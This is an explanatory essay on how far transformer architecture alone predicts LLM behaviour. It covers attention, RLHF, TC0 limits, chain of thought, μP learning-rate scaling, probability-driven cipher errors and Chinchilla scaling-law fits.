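# Can the behaviour of large language models under scaling and RLHF be predicted from the transformer mechanism alone?

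## The question, and how these models are built

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Repeating that step produces essays, computer programs and conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and nearly all LLMs share one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers change these models in two main ways. They make them larger and train them on more text, which is called scaling, and they fine-tune them on people's judgements of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both change what the models do, and the question is how much of that change could be predicted from the transformer design alone.

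In February 2026, writers publicly argued over a version of this question. Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article about Anthropic and its model, described an LLM as "a monumental pile of small numbers" and called such models black boxes that nobody really understands. *A.I. Isn't People*, an essay in the newsletter Today in Tabs, called the black-box claim false. It cited *microgpt*, in which Andrej Karpathy had just fitted the complete algorithm, including training, into 200 lines of Python and written that everything else is "just efficiency". On this view, Claude does the same thing as those 200 lines, only more of it. The essay was about understanding, but its claim can easily be extended to forecasting, to say that anyone who understands attention and next-token prediction knows what the model will do.

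Other writers think that almost none of the behaviour can be predicted from this knowledge. Levinstein, in a series of posts explaining transformers, grants that people understand the architecture but says they don't know which algorithms a network learns in training. Kelsey Piper goes further and proposes a rule that makes no use of the architecture. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, she writes that, for almost any task at a computer, the best predictions about Claude come from asking what a very smart and very motivated human would do.

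### From text to probabilities

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama 3). These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things to them.

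The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the word "it": to continue the sentence sensibly, the network needs to bring in whichever earlier word "it" refers to, and that word differs from sentence to sentence. The calculation runs as follows. Three matrices turn the list of numbers at position t into a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The network multiplies the query at t with the key at every position s up to and including t, which yields one score per position, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

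weight of s for t = exp(qₜ · kₛ) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ · kᵣ)

Position t then receives the sum of the values vₛ, each multiplied by its weight. The sum leaves out positions after t, so the network cannot use later tokens. Working models also rescale the scores and run many of these "attention heads" in parallel. After attention, a small network called a feed-forward block transforms each position separately.

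After the last layer, a final matrix produces one score zᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary. The same exponential formula, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities: exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again. The program can divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a low temperature it almost always picks the most likely token, and at a high temperature it picks less likely tokens more often.

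Designers choose the shapes of all these matrices but not the numbers inside them, which start out random. The layout contains no rules for grammar, chess or politeness.

### Pretraining

Training sets the network's weights. The developers run the network over a body of text (1 to 20 trillion tokens, by Krishnamurthy's estimate) and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty for one position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token, and the average penalty over the text is called the cross-entropy loss, or loss. The developers then use calculus to work out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the procedure repeats with the next batch of text.

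Karpathy's toy version learns to produce people's names from an alphabet of 27 tokens. The blog post *microgpt demystifying llms* reports that its loss starts near 3.3 and falls to about 2.37 after 500 steps. The starting loss can be calculated without running the model, because a network that assigns equal probability to all 27 tokens has a loss of ln 27, or 3.30. The later loss is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about eleven tokens (e to the power 2.37 is 10.7). No one could calculate it from the code, because it depends on how regular the names are.

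This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and typed "who was the president in 1880". Instead of answering, it continued the sentence with invented details in the style of a political history. GPT-2 is a weak model, as Piper concedes, which explains some of the nonsense. But stronger base models can also continue a question without answering it, because in ordinary text a question is often followed by something other than its answer.

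### Fine-tuning

Several further stages turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers continue next-token training on a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. RLHF then begins with people comparing answers. Annotators see two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer A a score R(A) that accounts for the choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

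probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

so a lead of one point means that annotators should prefer A about 73% of the time. Once trained, the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, minus a penalty for straying from the model it started as. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes them than the old one did. It is zero when the two models agree. Krishnamurthy compares it to an elastic band.

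Instruction tuning and RLHF change the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) makes this point to correct the popular picture of RLHF as a filter added to a neutral core, and notes that fine-tuned variants of one base model can behave differently although they share architecture and pretraining. Yet RLHF uses only 100 million to 10 billion tokens by Krishnamurthy's estimate, at most one percent of even a modest pretraining run. This is why the two camps can disagree about the same pipeline. A reader of Piper's article replied that every LLM at every stage is still a next-token predictor and that fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution. This is a correct description of the output, but it can't be used to predict where the distribution will shift.

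Current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer instead of a reward model. A compiler or a set of unit tests can grade code. For the school mathematics problems in nanochat, another of Karpathy's teaching programs, a few lines of code extract the final number from the response and award 1 if it is right and 0 if it is not. RLVR supplements RLHF rather than replacing it, because it works only where such a check exists, and no program can verify that a poem is good or a reply tactful. A forecaster can read an RLVR grader's code before training begins, whereas the RLHF reward comes from a network whose scores reflect the tastes of particular annotators.

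### What "from the mechanism alone" permits

Much of the quarrel comes from leaving open what the person making the forecast is supposed to know. In what follows, a mechanism-only prediction is one that draws on these things and no others:

- the layout of the network, meaning its kinds of layers, their number and width, the length of text it can take in and the size of its vocabulary;
- the next-token objective, that is, the cross-entropy loss;
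- the learning rule, which is gradient descent from random starting weights.

The forecaster also has to know the question, for instance that the developers will multiply the number of weights by ten, or that RLHF will follow. The forecaster may not use anything else, including the training text, the finished weights, the annotators' comparisons, and measurements of any trained model, even a smaller one. Even predicting that a model will write fluent English breaks this rule, because it relies on a fact about the training text.

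In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained standard GPT networks, starting from random weights, only to predict the next character in records of 16 million chess games between humans. He did not give them the rules or any representation of the board. The larger of his two networks, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest setting, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo. To test whether the network represented the board position internally, Karvonen trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the contents of each square using only the network's internal values. The probe was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% when he applied the same method to an untrained network.

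If the same untrained network is trained on novels instead, it will produce passable or poor prose and be unable to play chess, though only the list of characters in the program has changed. This is a thought experiment, but there are similar examples. *microgpt demystifying llms* notes that one can replace the names with city names or short poems and leave the rest of the code alone. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) works with two networks of identical architecture, one trained on Karvonen's chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games in which a program picked legal moves at random. Both networks follow the rules of their game. The chess network also estimates how strong the players are, because this helps to predict a human's next move. The Othello moves were random, so those games contain no player strength to estimate.

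The argument against the strict reading is that two systems with the same mechanism must receive the same mechanism-only prediction, even when they behave differently. The prediction is then either wrong about at least one of them or so loose that it covers both. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) makes the same point with a model trained on baseball and a model trained on baking. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction cannot explain why the first gives good answers about no-hitters and poor ones about whisking eggs.

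Few people hold the strict reading once someone spells it out. Today in Tabs itself includes the data when it defines an LLM as a statistical model of data joined to a mechanism for producing more data like it. But knowing the training text as well does not settle how a model will behave. A model would minimise its training loss by matching how often each token follows a given passage in that text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared real models with this ideal and found departures, especially where the text leaves the next token truly uncertain. The frequencies also give no forecast for sequences that are absent from the training text. In a random sample of 100 games by Karvonen's network, every one had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn. After that, the frequencies of whole games offer no guidance, and what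 the network does depends on how it generalises. The remaining question is how much a forecaster has to add to the mechanism, and how much each addition improves the forecast.

### Other predictors, and how to judge them

There are three alternatives to a forecast made from the mechanism alone. One is a fitted law, which estimates the constants of a formula from past training runs and extrapolates. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which the loss depends in an almost law-like way on the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation used. Such a formula describes transformers, and people often credit it to knowledge of how transformers work, but its constants come from measurement.

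A forecaster can also look inside the trained network for a learned circuit, a computation that training has put into the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes Anthropic's research on how Claude decides where to break a line of text. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line on helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Neither the architecture nor the training objective specifies this method. Knowing what a network has learned can support forecasts. Karvonen erased a piece from his network's internal board, left the written record of the game unchanged, and expected the network to make moves that would be legal without that piece. Its moves were legal on the altered board 92% of the time, compared with about 41% when nothing was erased.

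A behavioural model predicts what a system will do from its traits, goals, incentives or past scores, without examining its weights. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) defends this practice with the example of a thermostat, which responds to temperature in a regular, measurable way even though it is only a bimetallic strip obeying physics. Piper's smart, motivated human is also a behavioural model. She doesn't report how often its predictions were right or wrong, and a reader objected that Claude could not really operate graphical software, which such a human can do easily.

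That objection at least shows that her rule can fail, which is one of three things to require of any forecast. The forecast "the output will resemble the training text" can hardly fail, because the records contain both brilliant moves and blunders, and it fits either.

The forecast should also come before the result. When Karvonen started games from boards scrambled by 20 random moves, his larger network's win rate dropped from about 70% to 17%. He suggests that the network was continuing the game as weak players would. The evidence favours this explanation, because adding an internal "high skill" signal raised the win rate to 43%. The explanation is good and fits the next-token objective neatly, but he offered it after seeing the drop, and he could have explained the opposite result just as neatly if the network had kept playing well.

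Finally, a forecast has to beat simple extrapolation, such as drawing a line through the scores of the last three models to predict the fourth, or guessing that the next version of an assistant will behave much like the present one. An account of the mechanism that gives the same prediction may be true, but it doesn't improve the forecast.

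## What the architecture and the training objective predict by themselves

The firmest predictions from the mechanism alone are proofs about what a transformer cannot compute. These proofs hold for any setting of the weights, so they apply regardless of what text the developers use or how long they train. Predictions about how to train a large network and what kinds of mistakes it will make require a little more than the mechanism.

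### What one pass through the network can compute

A transformer with 32 layers uses the same 32 layers to produce its next token, however long the prompt is. A longer prompt adds parallel computation, because the layers run at every position, but it doesn't add sequential steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) formalizes this limit by proving that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0.

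Computer scientists define TC0 using circuits, meaning diagrams of logic gates, not the learned circuits found inside trained networks. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, for some number k. All gates except NOT can take any number of inputs, so a single threshold gate can compute a majority vote among a million bits. As the input length n grows, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and the longest path from input to output must stay within a fixed limit. A problem belongs to TC0 if such circuits solve it at every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that one simple program can write out the circuit for any given length.

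Transformers fit this description because attention computes weighted sums over positions, and threshold gates can add many numbers in a fixed number of stages. The feed-forward blocks process each position separately, and the number of layers is fixed, so the total depth stays constant.

The proof assumes that the number of bits in each number inside the network grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. That is enough to point to any position in the text, but too little to store the whole text. The assumption is generous, because real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that the limit holds even at precisions far beyond practical use. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers that answer directly tend to place them inside TC0.

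To see what this rules out, suppose that five cups stand in a row, someone reads out n instructions that each rearrange the whole row, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. There are only 120 possible orders, so the task needs little memory, but a person following along would update the order n times, one update after another. A faster method merges instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at once, then keeps merging the results in pairs until one is left. This takes about log₂ n rounds, which is 10 for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with n, but the number of layers is fixed.

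Some tasks of this kind have a shortcut, such as checking whether a string has an even number of 1s. A network can count the 1s all at once because their order doesn't matter. Rearrangements of four or fewer cups also have enough structure for a constant-depth method, but no such method is known for five. Barrington showed in the 1980s that a constant-depth threshold circuit for the five-cup task would yield one for every problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, though the question has been open for about 40 years. If they are right, every fixed transformer, whatever its size and training, gets some sequences of five-cup rearrangements wrong in a single pass once the sequences are long enough.

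This prediction could be proved wrong, and it covers models that nobody has built yet, but it includes no number for "long enough". Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their result is asymptotic and doesn't stop a practical transformer from solving such problems when n is small. We therefore can't use it to predict whether next year's model will track 30 rearrangements without writing anything down.

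Measurements of what models do in a single pass show how loose the bound can be. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on graphs in which several chains of equal length lead out from a central node. Given the list of connections and the node at the end of one chain, the model has to name the first node on the way there. Since all the chains look alike near the centre, it has to trace the route internally. Each trained model saw problems of only one length and got feedback only on its final answer. An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million weights learned to handle three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off and worked examples in the prompt, reached seven. These figures are generous, because the paper counted a depth as reached if a model did detectably better than chance.

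The architecture doesn't explain these ceilings, and no circuit bound yields the numbers three, five and seven. In earlier work, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems traced at least 15 steps in one pass. Language models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never got beyond guessing, but models trained on five steps could manage up to eight. The weights for a longer search exist, but gradient descent does not find them when the only signal is whether the final answer is right.

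### Writing out the steps

The limit applies to one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their formal model excludes a transformer that reads its own output, as language models do when they write text. In the cup problem, a language model can write down the order after every instruction, so that each new line depends only on the previous line and one more instruction. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The network runs at least n times in sequence for n instructions, so the depth of the whole computation grows with the problem.

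How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a number of steps proportional to log n adds little, because the model can still solve only problems that need a very small working memory that grows like log n. If the number of steps may grow as a power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of n. A number of steps proportional to n is enough for the five cups, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program.

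Experiments agree with the direction of these results. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the search, the models solved 20-step problems, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 training updates. The theory counts only partly as a prediction, though, because the proofs came after experiments in 2021 and 2022 had shown that writing out steps improves a model's reasoning. The proofs do give a reason to expect the largest gains on tasks whose steps depend on one another.

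### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

These proofs show that suitable weights exist. Predicting behaviour also requires knowing whether training will find them, and in particular whether a model trained on short inputs will do the same task correctly on long ones. More recently, theorists have tried to answer this using C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count how many earlier positions satisfy a condition and compare such counts. These programs cannot do some tasks that look just as easy, such as remembering which of two symbols appeared last. The claim is that transformers will generalise to longer inputs on the tasks that C-RASP can express and fail to do so on the others.

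*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli et al., 2026) made this claim precise for regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. One example is the set of strings built by joining copies of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and another uses "ab" and "aabb". C-RASP can express the first but not the second, although the two look almost equally hard and both need only a handful of memory states. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters also worked on longer strings from the first language, but failed on longer strings from the second. Theories based only on what a transformer can represent had not explained this difference.

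Yang and colleagues found a procedure that takes a description of a regular language and decides whether it belongs to C-RASP, in time polynomial in the size of the language's algebraic description. The prediction can therefore be made before training a network. They tested it on 125 languages by training small GPT-2-style networks on strings of up to 50 symbols to report, after each symbol, the state of the machine that recognises the language. They then tested the networks on strings of up to 500 symbols. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP, but usually collapsed soon after length 50 for the others.

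This is about as good as a prediction from the mechanism gets, but the experiment's design favoured it. The networks received no information about position except what the order of the text provides, as the theory requires. For each language, the researchers picked the configuration that did best on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that mastered the training lengths, and plotted the best of those. This selection makes the failures convincing, but it means the successes show the best that training can produce, which may differ from what it usually produces.

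The theory is also weak at predicting how much training a transformer needs. It assumes an idealised learner that always chooses the simplest network that fits the data, and it guarantees success only after training on sufficiently long inputs. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute the sufficient length for C-RASP programs in general. For transformers with a fixed number of bits, a computable bound does exist, but it is exponential, and they showed that it cannot be improved. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) discusses a family of parity tasks on which the theory predicts success but transformers appear to fail in practice. It suggests that they might succeed after an astronomically large number of examples. This may be true, but the prediction is hard to refute if any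 failure can be attributed to too little data.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with standard position encodings and a fixed set of symbols, chains of thought that C-RASP can express solve only problems inside TC0. So the TC0 limit, which written reasoning steps had removed, returns when the model must also work correctly beyond the lengths it trained on. The paper identifies two obstacles. Long chains of thought require a model to copy arbitrary strings repeatedly and to find the most recent value of something that has changed many times, and transformers do neither reliably at new lengths.

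Kraus and colleagues used this diagnosis to design better chains of thought. They gave each position a unique label to help the model find its place, and had the model record each change of value as "old value, new value" so that it could recover the current value by counting. They trained networks with 25 million weights on problems of up to 30 symbols and tested them on problems of up to 60. On the parity task, the model generalised to twice the training length when it recorded changes, but failed with an ordinary chain of thought. On rearrangements of five objects, it generalised to 1.7 times the training length with labels alone, and further when it also recorded changes. Labels introduced through examples in the prompt also generally helped three existing models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

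Copying appears to remain hard for much larger models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on strings of 1,000 letters, each made by repeating a short block of a's and b's and then flipping some letters at random. Many parts of such a string are almost identical, so a model can confuse one position with another.

### Learning rates for wider networks

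The mechanism can also yield advice on how to train a large model. Developers have to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each weight moves at every step of gradient descent. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and wastes computation if it is too low. Developers usually find a good value by trial and error, which is affordable for a small network but very expensive for a large one. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider, so the value found on a small network is wrong for a large one.

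Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and the starting weights so that the best settings stay the same at every width. The rules follow from how sums grow with the number of terms. In a layer of width n, each output is a sum over n inputs, hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ, where each input xⱼ is assumed to have a size of about 1.

Before training, the weights Wᵢⱼ are random and can be positive or negative, so most of the terms in hᵢ cancel and the sum of n terms grows like √n. To keep hᵢ at a size of about 1, the starting weights must be about 1/√n in size.

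The changes made by training, by contrast, add up without cancelling. The gradient for Wᵢⱼ is xⱼ times a factor that depends only on the output i. When the same input comes round again, each weight's change is multiplied by the same xⱼ, so the n terms in the change to hᵢ all have the same sign. Adam, the most common version of gradient descent for language models, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η. Each term is therefore roughly of size η, and their sum grows like ηn. If η stays fixed and the width doubles, each step changes the layer's output twice as much. To keep the change at the same size, η has to shrink like 1/n.

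The final matrix needs smaller starting weights than the hidden layers. During training, its input features shift in directions that line up with its weights, so the effect of these shifts on the output also grows in proportion to the width n. The weights must be of size 1/n to prevent this growth. The embeddings need no adjustment, because the network looks up one list of numbers per token and does not sum over the width.

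| Part of the network | Size of starting weights | Learning rate (Adam) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | constant | constant |
| Hidden matrices | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Final matrix | 1/n | 1/n |

For a network 16 times wider, the hidden matrices start with weights a quarter as large and train at a sixteenth of the learning rate. Queries and keys become aligned during training, so μP computes attention scores by dividing their dot product by the number of entries in each, whereas standard transformers divide by the square root of that number. The "maximal update" in μP's name means that every layer changes as much as it can without the changes growing without bound as the width increases. Smaller learning rates would also prevent unbounded growth, but the features of a very wide network would then barely change during training.

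Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested the rules in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million weights, then used them without further tuning to train a model the size of the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. The large model outperformed the published results for that version of GPT-3, and the search used 7% of the compute needed to pretrain the large model once. BERT-large, an older Google language model with 350 million weights, also beat its published results when trained with settings found on a 13-million-weight model.

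The argument gives only the powers of n. The best learning rate at the small width still has to be measured in a training run. The forecast for the large model therefore resembles a fitted law, except that the exponents come from theory and only the constant comes from data.

The mathematics also describes a limit in which the width goes to infinity while the numbers of layers and training steps stay fixed. It implies that the best settings stop drifting as networks get wider, but not how wide a network must be before the drift is negligible. Developers who enlarge a model usually also use more layers, more text and larger batches, and Greg Yang and colleagues relied on experiments for these changes. Settings that guard against overfitting, such as weight decay, don't transfer by these rules, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the network. In *There Will Be a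 Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count hyperparameter transfer among the ways theory already helps practitioners, but concede that people still train neural networks mostly with methods found by trial and error.

### Errors foreseen from the training objective

μP can help developers train a better model, but it doesn't indicate what the model will get wrong. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to work this out by asking what problem training requires a language model to solve. They borrowed the approach from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, live on seeds that they buried months earlier, so one would expect them to have a better spatial memory than related birds that store less, and they do. Language models developed by predicting the next word of internet text, and so McCoy and colleagues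 expected them to do better when the text is probable, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Given the coded message and the size of the shift, there is exactly one right answer. The argument for expecting errors uses Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given the input is in effect looking for the output that maximises

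P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. If the network computed the first factor exactly, it would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second would have no influence. But a trained network only approximates the first factor. Suppose its estimate is ten times higher for the right sentence than for a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common as text. The product of the two factors is then ten times higher for the wrong sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

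They predicted two further effects. Models should do better on tasks that are common in the training text than on equally complex rare ones, because they have seen more examples. The probability of the input should also affect their accuracy, though less than the probability of the output. To test their predictions, the researchers chose tasks on which models make mistakes. They took their most probable sentences from a news site. For the less probable ones, they replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical alternatives, and for the least probable ones, they also shuffled the words. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy followed the predicted pattern.

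| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a 13-place shift cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | common or rare variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in a 13-place shift cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4's individual mistakes also fit the explanation. It decoded the odd name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". With a shift of 12 places, it decoded a remark about something not exactly planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English with little connection to the input. Shifts of 13 are much more common online than other shifts because forum users hide spoilers with them.

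McCoy and colleagues say that a model is shaped by its training task, its training text and its architecture. The training task suggests that probability will matter, but we need the text to know which outputs and tasks are probable, so their prediction doesn't strictly follow from the mechanism alone. The argument barely depends on the architecture, and would apply equally to any other network that learned to predict the same text and approximated the cipher imperfectly. McCoy and colleagues also predict only that one case will be harder than another. They never say that a model can't do the harder one, and they don't derive the size of the gap.

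OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, offered a new test because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. Across the four tasks that varied this probability, o1 also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the right answer was improbable.

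Task rarity had a weaker effect. At first o1 scored about the same on common and rare variants, but many of its scores were close to perfect, which left little room for a difference. When the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i", it did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Token use could differ even when accuracy was about the same. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

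McCoy and colleagues regard these results as support for their approach because training for reasoning improved o1's performance on reasoning tasks, while training on next-word prediction still affected its behaviour. But beforehand they had thought that o1 might either lose the old weaknesses or keep them. Their account was compatible with both outcomes, so it did not predict this one. To do so, it would need a way to weigh the effects of the two kinds of training against each other.

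Later work also uses the cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B do well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places and worse on others. Its method adds a general strategy, worked out by a model, to the prompt. This helped most on the rarer shifts, as one would expect if the models struggled with those shifts because they had too little practice with them. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) examines the second factor in the Bayes formula. It constructs coded messages that offer no evidence for any particular shift and asks the model which one was used, so the answers reveal which shifts the model prefers by default.

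The o1 results are now two years old, and this kind of prediction becomes harder to check by counting errors as models improve, because a model may decode every message correctly. The number of tokens it uses may still show which messages are harder for it.

Simon and colleagues expect the theory of deep learning to describe mainly coarse, aggregate quantities, and the predictions in this section fit that expectation. The TC0 limit and the μP adjustment are the same for a network trained on chess games as for one trained on novels. By the argument from probability, each network will lean towards whatever is common in its training text, but finding out what that is requires looking at the text. None of these results gives a reason to expect that Karvonen's network would build an internal chessboard. They don't even show how low a larger model's loss will be, which developers estimate from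 power laws fitted to smaller training runs.

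## Predicting the loss of larger models

Developers forecast the loss of a large model by fitting a law to smaller training runs and extrapolating it. Deriving the law would instead mean calculating its constants, especially the exponent that sets how fast the loss falls, without training the smaller models first. Developers have used extrapolation to guide the training of language models since about 2020, but the first published claim to calculate an exponent for real text from theory appeared in 2026.

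### Curves fitted to past training runs

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of transformers falls smoothly as developers add weights, training text or computation. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give their formula for the loss L of a model with N weights that trains on D tokens:

L = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β

The constants N₀, D₀, α and β come from measured runs. With unlimited data the formula reduces to (N₀/N)^α, which is a power law, so every tenfold increase in N cuts the loss by the same percentage. With unlimited data and unlimited weights, the formula gives a loss of zero. The loss on real text can't reach zero, because even a perfect predictor would often be unsure of the next word.

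Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, the second term is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of having too little text. According to Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team then built a model called Chinchilla by following its own advice, and the formula now goes by that name. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its forecast loss is

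1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about seven tokens, and the floor of 1.69 is equivalent to spreading it over about five and a half. The calculation is an extrapolation, because Chinchilla has about four times as many weights as the largest models in the fit and was trained on almost three times as many tokens as the longest runs. By the same calculation, training a larger model on the same text could lower the loss by at most 0.083, and training the same model on more text could lower it by at most 0.163.

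The transformer mechanism contributes little to this forecast. The network's layout gives N and the training compute C, which is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. The five constants have to be measured. Adding the two shortages together is also an empirical choice, and Barkeshli and colleagues object that it has no strong theoretical basis.

Developers mostly use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Since C is proportional to N times D, doubling the size of the model halves the text it can be trained on. Minimising L under this constraint gives a best N that grows like C^(β/(α+β)) and a best D that grows like C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, N and D should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. With ten times the compute, developers should then use about 3.2 times the weights and 3.2 times the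 text. Kaplan and colleagues had found exponents of 0.73 for weights and 0.27 for text, which give 5.4 times the weights and only 1.9 times the text for the same increase in compute.

A large part of this disagreement came from how the two groups counted weights. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, which make up a much larger share of the weights in a small model than in a large one. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both results with transformers of only two layers. They got exponents of 0.74 and 0.39 when they left out the embeddings, and nearly equal exponents when they included them. Other researchers had already attributed the discrepancy to both the embeddings and learning-rate schedules.

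### How firmly the runs determine the constants

The Chinchilla constants were also wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the same formula.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
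| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best number of tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |
| Forecast loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Forecast with 100 times the weights and text | 1.75 | 1.85 |

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β as 0.2849 but printed it as 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical run on 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also stopped too early, as they later confirmed, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. The early stop explains why they reported such a narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent for the best N. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

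The last two rows of the table come from putting each set of constants into the formula. At Chinchilla's own size, the two forecasts differ by 0.04. With 100 times as many weights and 100 times as much text, they differ by 0.10, and the old forecast of 1.75 is below 1.82, the lowest loss the new constants allow. A formula can therefore look accurate for the next model and still give poor forecasts further ahead. The refitted constants are also uncertain, especially B, whose standard error is about 1,300.

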